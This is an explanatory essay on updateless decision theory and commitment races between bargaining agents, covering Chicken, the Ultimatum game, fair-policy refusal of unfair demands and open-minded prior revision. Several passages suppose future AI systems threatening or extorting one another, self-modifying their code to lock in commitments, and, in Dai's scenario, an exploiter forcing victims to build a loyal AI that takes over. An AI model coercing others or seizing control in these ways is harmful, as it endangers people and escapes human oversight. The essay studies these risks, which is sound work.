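# Bargaining and commitment races between updateless agents

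## How choosing a policy in advance leads to a race to commit

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. On the usual account, the agent learns what it can about its situation, updates its probabilities, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009, drops the updating. A UDT agent evaluates policies, which are plans that assign an action to each possible observation. It chooses the policy with the highest expected utility according to its prior, the probabilities it assigned before it observed anything, and follows that policy whatever it has since observed.

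Choosing a policy in advance works well for a single agent, but it gets harder when two such agents want different things. Each would like the other to treat its policy as fixed and adapt to it, so each has a reason to settle on a policy before learning the other's. If both do so, they may be bound to incompatible demands. Writers on the subject call this a commitment race.

### Updateless decision theory

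The usual argument for UDT starts from a thought experiment that Nesov (2009) introduced in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an honest being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega gives the agent $1,000, but only if the agent is the kind that would have paid on heads. (Nesov had heads and tails the other way round and a prize of $10,000; the smaller prize is enough.)

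An updateful agent first updates on what it has learned and then picks the best action. When it sees heads, it refuses to pay, because paying costs $100 and brings in nothing. Omega foresees the refusal, so the agent gets nothing on tails either. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450, while refusing is worth zero, so an agent that could bind itself in advance would gain by committing to pay. A UDT agent doesn't need to bind itself, because on heads it does what it would have committed to do.

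*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a researcher who can predict an AI system's behavior from its source code and has a computer virus that, once released, will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the system pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only when quite sure of being paid. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so an updateful system would pay, and the researcher, predicting this, releases it. A system that follows the best policy would refuse, so the researcher doesn't release the virus. This policy prevents the attack only because the researcher acts on the prediction. If the researcher had already resolved to release the virus regardless, refusing would cost both sides at least $150 million.

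Demski (2019) describes three main versions of UDT in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*. UDT 1.0 chooses the action that is the best response to its observation according to the prior. UDT 1.1 chooses the best whole policy according to the prior, then does what that policy prescribes for its observation. UDT 2 treats policies as programs and also decides how long to think before choosing one.

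The change from UDT 1.0 to UDT 1.1 matters when several players have to coordinate. Slepnev, in *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, imagines Alice and Bob in separate rooms, each with two buttons. An experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and the two orders may differ. If both obey, each wins $500; if only one does, each wins $100; if neither does, they get nothing. A UDT 1.0 player told to press button 1 looks for a proof of what happens if everyone who got that order obeys, and finds none, because the payoff also depends on a player who may have got the other order. A UDT 1.1 player compares whole plans, and "press whichever button you are told to press" provably earns $500.

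Alice and Bob want the same thing here. Slepnev argues that in any game where all players share one utility function, "everyone uses UDT" is an equilibrium that gives them the highest expected utility available. This result does not apply when the players' utilities differ. Slepnev leaves even the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma to a future theory of bargaining and doubts that anyone will ever reduce game theory to decision theory.

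Dai has become less confident too. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (September 2023), Dai listed seven problems that the updateless approach had brought to light. One is that game theory looks more confusing for UDT agents than for agents that weigh only what their actions cause. Another is that commitment races extend into logical time, the order in which agents' reasoning depends on one another's conclusions. If Alice works out what Bob's program will do and then decides, she comes after Bob in logical time, even if she acts before him by the clock. Dai knew of no definitive solutions to any of the seven and wrote that "most are wide open". A commenter with a rival research program objected that the work was further along than that, but Dai read the reply and did not change the verdict.

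### Chicken

The problem is easiest to see in the game of Chicken. Two drivers head toward each other, and each can dare (drive straight) or swerve. These are the payoffs to one driver, and the other driver's are symmetric.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Dare** | 0 | −10 |

Suppose first that one driver can predict the other. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) analyze a version in which a predictor works out Alice's policy, chooses the best response to it, and moves first. Alice sees the move and then makes her own. If Alice is updateful, she swerves when she sees the predictor dare, since −1 beats −10. The predictor knows this and dares, so she gets −1. If Alice is updateless, she can adopt the policy of daring whatever she sees. The predictor's best response is then to swerve, and she gets 0. Even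 though the predictor moved first, it had to adapt to her policy. Macé and colleagues conclude that an agent has an advantage in a commitment race if others know it to be updateless.

Now put a UDT agent in each car and let neither see what the other will do. Each has to work from its prior. Let *p* be the probability that an agent assigns to the other driver swerving. Then:

- daring is worth −10(1 − *p*);
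- swerving is worth −0.5*p* − (1 − *p*), which comes to −1 + 0.5*p*.

Daring is better when 9.5*p* > 9, or when *p* is above 18/19 (about 0.947). Suppose each agent estimates *p* at 0.96, perhaps because most of the drivers it can imagine would rather lose face than crash. Daring then has an expected payoff of −0.4 and swerving −0.52, so both agents dare and each gets −10, even though both calculated correctly. If both had started from 0.94, they would have swerved and each gotten −0.5.

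The calculation assumes that neither agent treats its own choice as determining the other's. Two copies of the same program would do so if each knew the other was a copy. A UDT agent reasons about its algorithm's output wherever the algorithm is running, which is why, as Soares and Fallenstein explain, it cooperates with an identical agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, two such copies would compare −0.5 for both swerving with −10 for both going straight, and swerve. Agents that different people built in different ways cannot count on their choices matching.

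The drivers can't work out what to expect from standard game theory either. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others', and Chicken has three. In one, the first driver dares and the second swerves. In another, they switch roles. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 18/19 and dares with probability 1/19, which gives each an expected payoff of about −0.53 and leads to a crash in one game out of 361 on average. Determining which equilibrium players will reach when a game has several is called the problem of equilibrium selection. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which it dares, so they crash if each aims for the one it prefers.

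A better decision theory would not obviously fix this. One commenter on Dai's post argues that the best strategy depends on who else is playing. Any sane agent swerves when it plays Chicken against a rock that always goes straight. If some ideal theory led to a unique outcome in every game, two agents using it against each other would have to get a symmetric result, such as tossing a shared coin to decide who swerves. The rock does better than that against the same opponent.

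Philosophers knew the pattern before anyone had formulated UDT. In *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992), a comment on Edward McClennen in *Philosophical Studies*, Gibbard noted that two Chicken players who each reason as if choosing first will die in a head-on crash.

### Why agents would hurry

So far, the drivers have ended up in a bad situation without trying to. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that a certain kind of agent would rush into it.

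Kokotajlo's argument is about "consequentialists" in a narrow sense, meaning agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and give no weight to history, including whether someone else maliciously created the options they face. Such agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and also cowards, because they give in to credible threats. In daily life, reputation restrains both habits. Even a consequentialist child may refuse to give a bully lunch money if giving it today means giving it all year. But this restraint fails when the stakes are high enough or reputation matters little. Repeated interaction does not reliably restore it because, by the folk theorem of game theory, a very wide range of outcomes, good and bad, can be equilibria of a repeated game.

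When two agents that choose their policies in advance bargain with each other, whichever commits first sets the terms. In the game of Chicken, for example, the first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other must then swerve or crash. Similarly, an agent is safe from extortion if, before the threat is made, it has credibly committed never to give in. Each agent therefore wants to commit early, but learning and thinking take time, so an agent that commits early knows less when it does. Each may also commit without knowing what the other has done, so both drivers can throw out their steering wheels and crash.

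Each agent learns about the other along its own subjective timeline, and at any point it gives way to the commitments it has learned of by then. An agent is therefore "first" if it binds itself before it learns that the other has done so, regardless of clock time, and both agents can be first in this sense.

Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as a way of making many commitments at once, and sees strong incentives for consequentialists to do it as soon as possible. A UDT agent is no longer a coward in the sense above, since it does not give in to a commitment merely because it has learned of it. A coward would therefore want to become a UDT agent, but the gain disappears if the other side has done the same, because then the other side does not give in either.

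Kokotajlo argues that agents will weigh the value of further thought against the value of committing early, but that the second motive pushes them to commit sooner than would otherwise be best. This is his reply to the objection that no intelligent agent would commit to something so stupid. He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing, which makes the pot grow, or taking the larger share and ending the game. Both gain if both keep passing, but each gains by stopping just before the other does. For instance, two AI systems might each resolve to punish bullies, with slightly different ideas of what demands are fair, and discover the difference only when they meet.

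Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, so there is no special reason to expect them among machines. Kokotajlo replies that machines' circumstances differ. A program can acquire a lifelong commitment through an edit to its code, and can more easily convince others that the commitment is real. Some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against, and some may not expect to live among equals who would remember a show of weakness. People also fight ruinous fights, mostly where no authority stands over them. The reply is plausible but rests on guesses about systems nobody had built in 2019, and Kokotajlo offered the whole post as "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held". A firmer note from September 2020 ranks the problem among the most important things to think about.

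### How the better predictor loses

A small game that Soares and Fallenstein take from a 2011 piece by Slepnev suggests that being cleverer can hurt an agent in such a race. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number it wrote, in dollars. Otherwise, neither receives anything. One player is a human, and the other is a UDT agent powerful enough to simulate the human completely.

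The human has only a vague idea of how UDT works but has heard that it is a very good predictor, and so writes 9, trusting the agent to predict this. The agent does, and writes 1, which earns it $1. Writing 0 would earn it nothing, and so would any number above 1, because the total would exceed 10. More generally, the agent's best reply to any number *n* from 0 to 9 is 10 − *n*, and the human does best by writing the highest number that still leaves the agent something to gain. That number is 9, because against a 10 the agent gets nothing whatever it writes and so has no reason to write 0.

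The human leaves with $9 and the agent with $1. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent, and liken the human's position to a "first mover advantage". The human moved first in logical time, because the agent's decision depended on the human's number, while the human needed only a rough but correct idea of how the agent would respond. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 10 is an equilibrium of this game, and the order of reasoning determined which one the players reached.

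The UDT agent in this story does not update on what it observes, but it does update on what it can calculate, so it works out that the human writes 9 and treats that as given. The natural fix is logical updatelessness, which means not letting one's policy depend on facts learned by calculation or proof, such as what another program outputs. Such an agent could still write 5 even after simulating a human who writes 9. A human who understood this in advance would also write 5, but one who did not would write 9, and both players would get nothing.

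It is also unclear how to build such an agent. Dai called this the "most obvious idea" but said nobody clearly knew how to make it work. A researcher who had been trying to formalize logical updatelessness with Demski replied to Dai's post that they had run into commitment races after a few months.

### Updateless agents against each other

Demski had reached a similar conclusion four years earlier, starting from UDT. A UDT agent has an advantage over an updateful agent because it decides first in logical time. If the players can find out each other's strategies, as game theory usually assumes, the updateful agent has to respond optimally to the UDT agent's strategy. The UDT agent can therefore bully its opponent in games like Chicken, or make itself impossible to bully.

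Two UDT agents have to decide at the same time, without seeing each other's decision. Demski compares this to asking people to coordinate by writing their decisions on slips of paper without peeking, which is a bad way to coordinate. Other kinds of agents also face simultaneous choices, but they can draw on what they have learned about how such players behave. A UDT agent may well adopt a policy of waiting and responding to evidence, but it has to choose that policy from its prior, and waiting looks attractive only if the prior gives it enough reason to expect trouble. Demski describes the result as a race to make "the most uninformed decision".

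The decision is also hard to make quickly. A policy is harder to choose than an action because it has to cover every case, yet the agent wants to choose quickly and in a simple, predictable way so that others will take its choice into account. Thinking for longer is itself a kind of updating. UDT 2 was supposed to deal with this by having the agent decide when to stop thinking, but this works only if the agent's early beliefs are good enough for it to recognize how poor they are. Logical induction, the best theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty that Demski knew of, guarantees almost nothing about the quality of beliefs formed in a short time. Any remedy has to address how much an agent should learn before it binds itself, given that learning more reduces its bargaining power.

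Demski sees no good reason to assume that two different agents share a prior. The assumption is reasonable within a single agent, which is why UDT coordinates well with its own past and future selves. People's expectations roughly match in practice because they have spent a long time learning about the same world, but an updateless agent sets that learning aside when it chooses its policy. Even starting with the same numbers would not be enough to prevent a collision. The two drivers above both began with 0.96 and crashed. If each had known how the other reasoned, each would have known that 0.96 was wrong for this particular opponent.

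In most accounts of how players come to share an equilibrium, they learn it over many rounds of real or imagined play. Demski takes this as a sign that agents need to do some updating, at least on logical facts, to coordinate at all, though it still seems wise to stay updateless about empirical facts. Demski is uncomfortable with treating the two so differently. Learning is also a problem because it turns a single game into a repeated one, where the folk theorem allows very bad equilibria as well as good ones.

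Some people have nonetheless hoped that updatelessness would end the race. They argue that an agent has no need to commit early if it can always follow the commitments a wiser version of its past self would have wanted to make. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, accepts part of this. If an agent can decide that way and can convince others that it does (both big assumptions, in DiGiovanni's view), it may avoid commitments that were foolish ex ante, given what it could have considered when it chose. For example, an agent that had merely overlooked an impartial way of dividing the gains would not be stuck with a commitment that ignored it.

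Two well-considered policies can still collide. Each updateless agent avoids conditioning on the other's demand, because knowing it would weaken its own position. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* explains that game theorists call two choices simultaneous when each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, even if one chooses earlier. So the agents are again playing simultaneous Chicken. The more each expects the other to swerve, the more incentive it has to dare, and the two may form those expectations from different priors. DiGiovanni adds that a fight that turns out badly ex post does not show that either side chose badly ex ante. For example, the drivers at 0.96 would have been wrong to swerve, given what they believed.

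DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, because a wider range of opponents will accept fair demands, which makes aggressive ones riskier. But agents can differ widely in what they value and in what they expect of strangers, and some may find an aggressive demand worth the risk.

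## The case that rational agents refuse unfair demands and need not race

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who devised timeless decision theory, a close relative of UDT, doubts that competent agents would race to commit. In a reply to Kokotajlo's post, he argued that races occur only between agents who "in some sense, act like idiots" when they meet an opponent that seems to be committed. Such agents give in to an opponent that looks immovable, and this gives the opponent a reason to look that way. If an agent's answer to a demand doesn't depend on how early or how firmly the other side committed to it, the other side gains nothing by committing first.

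### The arithmetic of refusal

Yudkowsky's example is the Ultimatum game, in which two players have $10 to split. The proposer demands a share, and the responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair. When the proposer demands *d* dollars, and *d* is more than 5, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/*d*. The proposer's expected payoff is then just under *d* × 5/*d* = $5, however much more than $5 it demands.

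| Proposer demands | Chance of acceptance (just under) | Proposer's expected payoff (just under) | Responder's expected payoff (about) | Expected loss to the pair (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83.3% | $5 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7 | 71.4% | $5 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $5 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $9 | 55.6% | $5 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

A proposer that asks for $5 always gets it, so every demand in the table earns the proposer slightly less on average than a fair demand. Committing early doesn't help, because a proposer that committed years ago to demanding $9 faces the same odds of acceptance as one that decided to just now. DiGiovanni calls this way of responding the Fair Policy in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*.

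Refusing every demand above $5 would also deter greed, but it would leave both players with nothing whenever somebody asked for $6. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety writer who described the policy at length in 2024, points out that its acceptance probabilities are the highest a responder can use without making it profitable to demand more than $5. In Yudkowsky's fiction, the probability falls a little further below this limit as the demand grows, so a proposer that asks for far too much does worse than one that asks for slightly too much, perhaps by honest mistake.

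The policy also changes the number game in which a human wrote 9 and left a perfect predictor with $1. A predictor that follows the fair policy writes 1 only about five times in nine, and otherwise writes a higher number, so that both get nothing. The human then gets a little less than $5 on average by writing 9, so writing 9 is worse than splitting evenly. Yudkowsky says he invented timeless decision theory because he suspected that two superintelligences who knew each other well would not be stuck with mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He recommends similar suspicion of any argument in which the weaker reasoner ends up with $9.

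The idea goes back to Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). Two programs that can read each other's code play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They earn 12 points each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. One program will cooperate in only three rounds, and only if the other cooperates in all four, which would give the other 9 points and itself 14. The other program would do better with 9 points than with the 8 from mutual defection, but if it would accept 9, nobody who reads its code has any reason to offer it 12. Yudkowsky's first remedy was to concede in steps, and the version with probabilities came later.

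### Threats and offers

Samin extends the policy to threats in general. An agent works out a fair outcome and tries to coordinate on it. If the other side insists on more, the agent gives in with a probability low enough that insisting doesn't benefit the other side.

In the game of Chicken above, the fair outcome is for both drivers to swerve and get −0.5 each. A driver who has thrown out the steering wheel gets 0 if the other swerves and −10 if not. If the other swerves with a probability just under 95%, the committed driver averages just under −0.5 and would have done better to agree to swerve. A driver who responds this way averages about −1.45 against a committed opponent, which is worse than the −1 from always giving in but much better than the −10 from never giving in. When an agent knows nothing about the other side's payoffs, Samin advises it not to give in.

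That advice would be disastrous if it covered everything that sounds like a threat. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished threats from warnings. Saying "I shall do X unless you do Y" is a threat if doing X would be worse for both people, and a warning if it would be worse only for the listener. Samin accepts a similar distinction. A bank that repossesses a house after missed payments is protecting its own interests, and would repossess even if doing so had never persuaded anyone to pay. Borrowers can accept or decline a loan on those terms, but a borrower who resists the bank as if it were an extortionist loses the house.

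Payoffs alone don't settle whether something is a threat, because an agent could alter itself to enjoy carrying out its threats. Samin would still count these as threats, since the agent changed its preferences to influence its victims. The fair policy therefore has to consider how the other side got its preferences. Kokotajlo's narrow consequentialists ignore this history, and Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky that reasoning about it falls outside his own definition. One reader of Samin's post noted that a sensible driver swerves to avoid a boulder, which gives schemers a reason to look like boulders. Samin replied that an agent should swerve for natural boulders but not for ones that somebody put there to make it swerve. To apply this principle, the agent has to know which kind it is facing, and that can be hard to tell.

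Parfit also considered what happens when deterrence fails. He imagined two people on an island, one of whom enslaves the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The slave becomes someone who visibly ignores all threats, and the slavery ends. One day the owner of the bomb forgets this and threatens to blow up the island over a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational to acquire the disposition to ignore threats, but irrational to act on it at that moment. Updateless agents reject that distinction, because they judge the refusal as part of a policy that was worth having. The fair policy needs the same reasoning on a smaller scale, since a responder that considers only the offer in front of it will always take $4 over nothing.

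The arithmetic also assumes a single offer, but real bargainers can make another. Suppose a responder who rejects a demand for $9 will then accept an even split. The proposer gets $9 about five times in nine and $5 the rest of the time, or roughly $7.20 on average, so opening with $9 earns more than offering an even split at the start. Samin suggests holding out until the other side has made its last offer and randomizing only then. But a rule strict enough to stop proposers from opening high and then settling would also block some honest second offers, such as a seller's lower price after another buyer fell through.

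### When both sides think they are being fair

Even if the proposer sincerely thinks it deserves $6, this policy makes the deal fail one time in six, and the two players together lose about $1.67 in expectation. The responder can't make an exception for sincerity, because then every greedy proposer would claim to be sincere.

Sincere disagreement is easy to reach once the problem is less symmetrical than splitting cash. Suppose two agents can reach any pair of payoffs in the area with corners (0, 0), (10, 0), (10, 5) and (0, 10), where the first number is Alice's payoff and the second is Bob's. If they fail to agree, both get 0. The best available outcomes lie on the line from (0, 10) to (10, 5), along which Bob gives up half a point for every point Alice gains. Economists have two standard proposals for what the agents should do:

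- The **Nash solution** is the outcome that maximizes the product of the two players' gains over disagreement. Along the line, the product is *a*(10 − *a*/2), where *a* is Alice's payoff. This rises all the way to *a* = 10, so the solution is (10, 5).
- The **Kalai-Smorodinsky solution** is the best outcome at which both players get the same fraction of the most they could hope for. Each could hope for 10 here, so their payoffs must be equal, and the solution is about (6.67, 6.67).

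Both solutions are reasonable. Nash's solution doesn't change when someone removes options that the players wouldn't have chosen anyway. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, new options that favor a player never leave that player worse off. Alice can sincerely hold to the Nash solution and Bob to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and each will think the other greedy. If Alice demands 10 and Bob follows the fair policy, he accepts with a probability just under 6.67/10, so the deal fails at least one time in three. If Bob demands 6.67 and Alice follows the fair policy, she turns him down about one time in four, because she thinks his fair share is 5.

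In his 2013 post, Yudkowsky avoids this problem by assuming a "magical" definition of the fair outcome and asking how to apply it. In his fictional society, children who keep playing come to share an idea of fairness, and fewer offers fail. Agents meeting for the first time can't rely on that. They also can't adjust their idea of fairness whenever others reject their demands, because an opponent could then reject demands to change it. Samin would allow such learning among children who grow up together, but not between strangers from different worlds.

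### Who adapts to whom

The alignment researcher Martín Soto argued that an opponent can use Yudkowsky's method against the agent that follows it. The method makes it unprofitable to demand $6 from someone who thinks $5 is fair. An opponent could similarly check which idea of fairness an agent holds and punish the agent according to how far that idea is from the opponent's own. The agent would then do best by adopting the opponent's idea.

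The payoff table contains a mild version of this. Against an opponent that insists on $6, the fair policy earns the responder about $3.33, while giving in would earn $4. So the responder would gain by accepting the proposer's idea of fairness, just as the proposer would gain slightly by accepting the responder's. Each has a policy that works well if the other adapts.

Yudkowsky denied that superintelligent agents would play a game in which whoever thinks one level further ahead gets $9. He expected them to act so that their opponents had no reason to try to be more sophisticated. If an opponent insisted on playing that game anyway, he would refuse everything below $9, and no amount of cleverness would help the opponent. Soto answered that this would hurt the opponent but also the agent, which would lose its $1. More importantly, the principle that nobody should gain by outthinking others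 is itself a higher-level idea of fairness, and Soto saw no reason why most superintelligences should share it. A young superintelligence that believes others are simulating and adapting to it has good reason to be stubborn. Yudkowsky described how agents could avoid the contest, but he gave little argument that agents with very different starting beliefs would all choose to.

DiGiovanni argues that the fair policy fully solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt it, or if an agent can count on its counterpart to choose the best response to the agent's policy, whatever that is. He doubts the second condition because the agent itself refuses to adapt to others, and others may refuse for the same reason. The first condition may also fail, because agents that accept the same decision theory may still model a situation differently or attend to different evidence. Experience won't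 necessarily lead them to the same policy either, since the best way to bargain depends on whom an agent expects to meet, and different agents will have met different opponents.

Suppose a proposer believes that one responder in ten is meek and will always accept $1, while the other nine follow the fair policy. A demand for $9 then earns $9 from the meek responder and almost $5 on average from the rest, or about $5.40 overall, compared with $5 for a fair demand. To deter it, the nine would have to cut their chance of accepting from 55.6% to below 50.6%. If more than five responders in nine were meek, the rest could not deter the demand even by refusing every time. In the comments on *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky recognized that the penalty has to be steep enough to deter unfair demands even when a few agents are exploitable.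 How steep depends on what proposers believe about the population, which a responder that commits early has to guess from its own prior.

The dispute came up again in April 2026 over DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict. The agenda recommends changes to bargaining that would help all parties without requiring them to agree on what is fair. Samin commented that smart agents would solve the problem anyway, and pointed to the fair policy. Samin argued that it doesn't matter if others commit first, because committing to threaten an agent with this policy is irrational. DiGiovanni replied that it is irrational only for someone who knows the agent has the policy, and that Bob may have committed before learning this, when he expected to meet someone with a different policy.

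DiGiovanni is right that a policy can deter only agents that take it into account before they commit. But Samin's approach limits the damage once an agent has committed. Against someone irrevocably committed to demanding $6, the fair policy still results in a deal five times in six, though it does less well against a demand for $9.

### What ordinary game theory predicts

In a 2008 economic model by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen, players do give in to commitments. Two negotiators can each try, at a small cost, to bind themselves to a demand before they bargain. Ellingsen and Miettinen eliminate every strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the other player does, then repeat this with the strategies that remain. If attempts to commit always succeed, three outcomes survive: one player takes everything, the other player takes everything, or there is a high probability of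 conflict. If attempts succeed with probability *q* below 1, only one outcome survives, and it ends in conflict with probability *q*². For example, if commitments work 90% of the time, conflict occurs in 81% of cases.

An example shows why both players try to commit. Suppose they have $10 and would split it evenly if neither were bound. Each can pay a small fee to try to bind itself to claiming everything, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9. Alice expects Bob to try. If she does nothing, she gets $5 only when his attempt fails, which is worth $0.50 on average. If she also tries, she gets $10 when she succeeds and he fails (a 9% chance) and $5 when both fail (a 1% chance), for an average of $0.95 before the fee. When Bob succeeds, she gets nothing either way, so trying costs her only the fee. Bob reasons the same way, so each averages $0.95 minus the fee, instead of the $5 from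 an even split. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* explains that such clashes may be unavoidable when players can try to commit only before negotiations begin and their attempts might fail.

Yudkowsky would not call these players rational, because each gives the whole $10 to anyone who manages to commit first. Suppose Bob followed the fair policy instead. If Alice bound herself to demand all $10, he would agree with a probability just under one half, and her expected payoff would be just under $5. She could have had $5 without paying to attempt a commitment, so she wouldn't attempt one. In the economists' model, a player has to acquire the ability to refuse and may fail, while Yudkowsky treats that ability as part of being rational.

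Other models give less alarming results. Dutta, in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, assumes that players can back down at a cost that depends on their demands. Bargainers who know each other well agree immediately, and when backing down is very costly the model leads to a single division, known as the Kalai solution. (This is a different rule from the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.)

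Real people also behave better than the theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had people divide 12 euros, with the proposer receiving 2 euros and the responder nothing if they failed to agree. In theory, selfish responders who could commit in advance to a minimum share would hold out for 10 euros, but the actual responders asked for about half. When both sides could commit at once, both again chose about half, and almost every deal went through in the later rounds. Without commitments, rejections remained common even in those rounds. An equal split of the money was not the only fair option, since splitting the gains from agreement equally would have given the proposer 7 euros and the responder 5. The players agreed on which kind of equality counted, but agents from different backgrounds may not.

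### From one game to a decision theory

Dai was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists, even in theory. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and others who worked on it seemed to have gotten stuck in the same place. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai did not know how to turn that reasoning into a decision theory, even one as informal as Dai's own first description of UDT 1.1. Yudkowsky agreed that there was "some basic structural issue here which I don't know how to resolve" and wrote that he had been describing properties a solution would need.

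In 2017, *Cooperative Oracles* formally generalized Yudkowsky's earlier idea by giving each player a utility function and a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. But this takes each player's idea of fairness as given, so it doesn't settle what that idea should be. Dai thought it just as plausible that there is no tidy answer, and that agents will try to win these races by being as clever as they can, or will mix racing with trade.

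Kokotajlo accepts that there may be no simple algorithm that handles such situations well, but is moderately optimistic. A wise person with good tools might do better than any neat decision theory. An agent could also refuse any action it recognizes as letting others exploit it, and put off thinking about what hostile agents might do until it has found a good way to bargain. Agents can also learn from the many norms of fairness in human history, including those of cultures in which people swore binding oaths. Kokotajlo also thinks the incentive to bully weakens as more agents acquire defenses, because bullies then get into damaging fights and others may gang up on them. Most agents, whether evolved or trained, will start out with some such defenses.

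Dai replied that humans are poor models because they give in to empty threats, such as the threat of hell, and governments often negotiate with terrorists. AI systems that learn from people or defer to them might be no better, and future threats may be unlike anything human instincts evolved to handle. Kokotajlo pointed out that most people would pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is rare because governments suppress it. Dai thought exploitation could become much worse. Today's exploiters have to keep their victims alive and fairly content, but a future exploiter could demand that its victims build an AI system loyal to it and let that AI take over.

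Kokotajlo still expects AI systems to handle such conflicts better than people do by default, but he agreed that systems that defer to humans would do only about as well as those humans. If AI does lead to terrible conflict, he thinks there is a good chance that this deference will be the reason, and a similar or greater chance that the reason will be people building naive consequentialists, knowingly or not.

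## The case for letting an updateless agent revise its prior

A UDT agent's policy can only be as good as the prior it comes from, and a commitment race gives the agent a reason to choose its policy while that prior is still crude. Even the fair policy requires guesses about who else is bargaining. One remedy is to let the agent correct its prior when it discovers something it had failed to consider, while keeping the bargaining power that comes from having a policy.

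### What a policy should depend on

Any such remedy has to deal with a trade-off that Soto (2024) describes in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. Learning helps an agent act well, but others can steer the agent through whatever its policy depends on, as the predictor did when it dared against an updateful Alice.

The same applies to facts that anyone could calculate. Suppose Omega runs the counterfactual mugging with the trillionth digit of pi in place of a coin, and asks for the $100 if the digit is even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit does best by planning to pay, as with the coin. If it first calculates that the digit is even and acts on this, it will refuse, and by its earlier estimate a policy of refusing loses money. The digit might be useful elsewhere, however. If the agent knew that it would need the digit only for a television quiz, it could commit to calculating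 the digit there, answering, and then forgetting it. But an agent usually can't list in advance all the situations in which a piece of information will help or hurt.

Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything and then deciding which information to use. If it takes all the information into account when deciding, its action still depends on that information, and others can steer it as before. If it ignores the information when deciding, it is following a rule it fixed in advance, which is updatelessness again.

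Yudkowsky replied that he didn't recognize updatelessness as a fear of information. An updateless agent reacts to news as its past self would have wanted, so "you should never need to remain ignorant of anything" unless an opponent punishes the agent for having learned something, and he expects such an opponent to lose by doing so. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, and admitted to having caricatured such agents as scared. The trade-off is about which information the agent lets its actions depend on. The agent has to decide this from its prior, and agents with different priors will decide differently and may end up in conflict.

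Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will solve this problem. As a machine improves at Go, it finds humans easier to beat, but not copies of itself. Bargaining may be more like playing against a copy, because smarter agents get better both at coordinating and at securing a bit more for themselves. The claim that their ability to coordinate will grow much faster needs its own argument.

### Closed and open minds

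Macé and colleagues consider agents whose priors leave out some possibilities altogether. A board-game player may make a plan without knowing a crucial rule, and a bargainer may commit to a demand without having conceived of its counterpart's idea of fairness. Awareness growth means coming to conceive of a possibility that one's prior left out.

Bayesian updating can't handle awareness growth, because it only shifts probability among possibilities the prior already contains. If Alice is certain that either X or Y is true, updating will never make her assign any probability to a third possibility, Z. She needs a new prior that covers all three.

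A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. Its behavior stays consistent over time, but the plan may be based on a badly incomplete picture of the situation. The plan may even prescribe a move that the newly discovered rule forbids, in which case it gives no guidance. An open-minded updateless agent asks what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of. It then switches to the policy that looks best under that prior, among those that fit what it has already done.

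When an updateless agent revises its prior, it doesn't treat the observation that prompted the revision as evidence. If Alice sees an opponent dare when she thought no opponent would, she adds reckless opponents to her list of possibilities. She remains updateless because she gives them the probability they should have had before the game, without raising it for what she just saw.

Macé and colleagues leave open how she should choose that probability. She could treat all types of opponent as equally likely, or consider what sort of evolutionary process might have produced her opponent. Philosophers have also proposed "reverse Bayesianism", which keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities fixed when a new one is discovered. This doesn't determine how likely the new possibility is, and critics argue that a discovery can change those ratios.

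### The crazy predictor

In the version of Chicken from the first section, a predictor foresees Alice's policy and moves first, and Alice does best by daring no matter what she sees. Suppose the predictor may be "crazy", meaning that it dares whatever her policy is. Such a predictor could still be rational, since it may have unusual preferences or may have committed itself because of a norm that Alice has never thought of.

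Let *p* be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy. If Alice always dares, a normal predictor swerves and she gets 0, but a crazy one crashes into her and she gets −10, so her expected payoff is −10*p*. If she swerves whenever the predictor dares, both types dare and she gets −1. So swerving is better when *p* is above 1/10.

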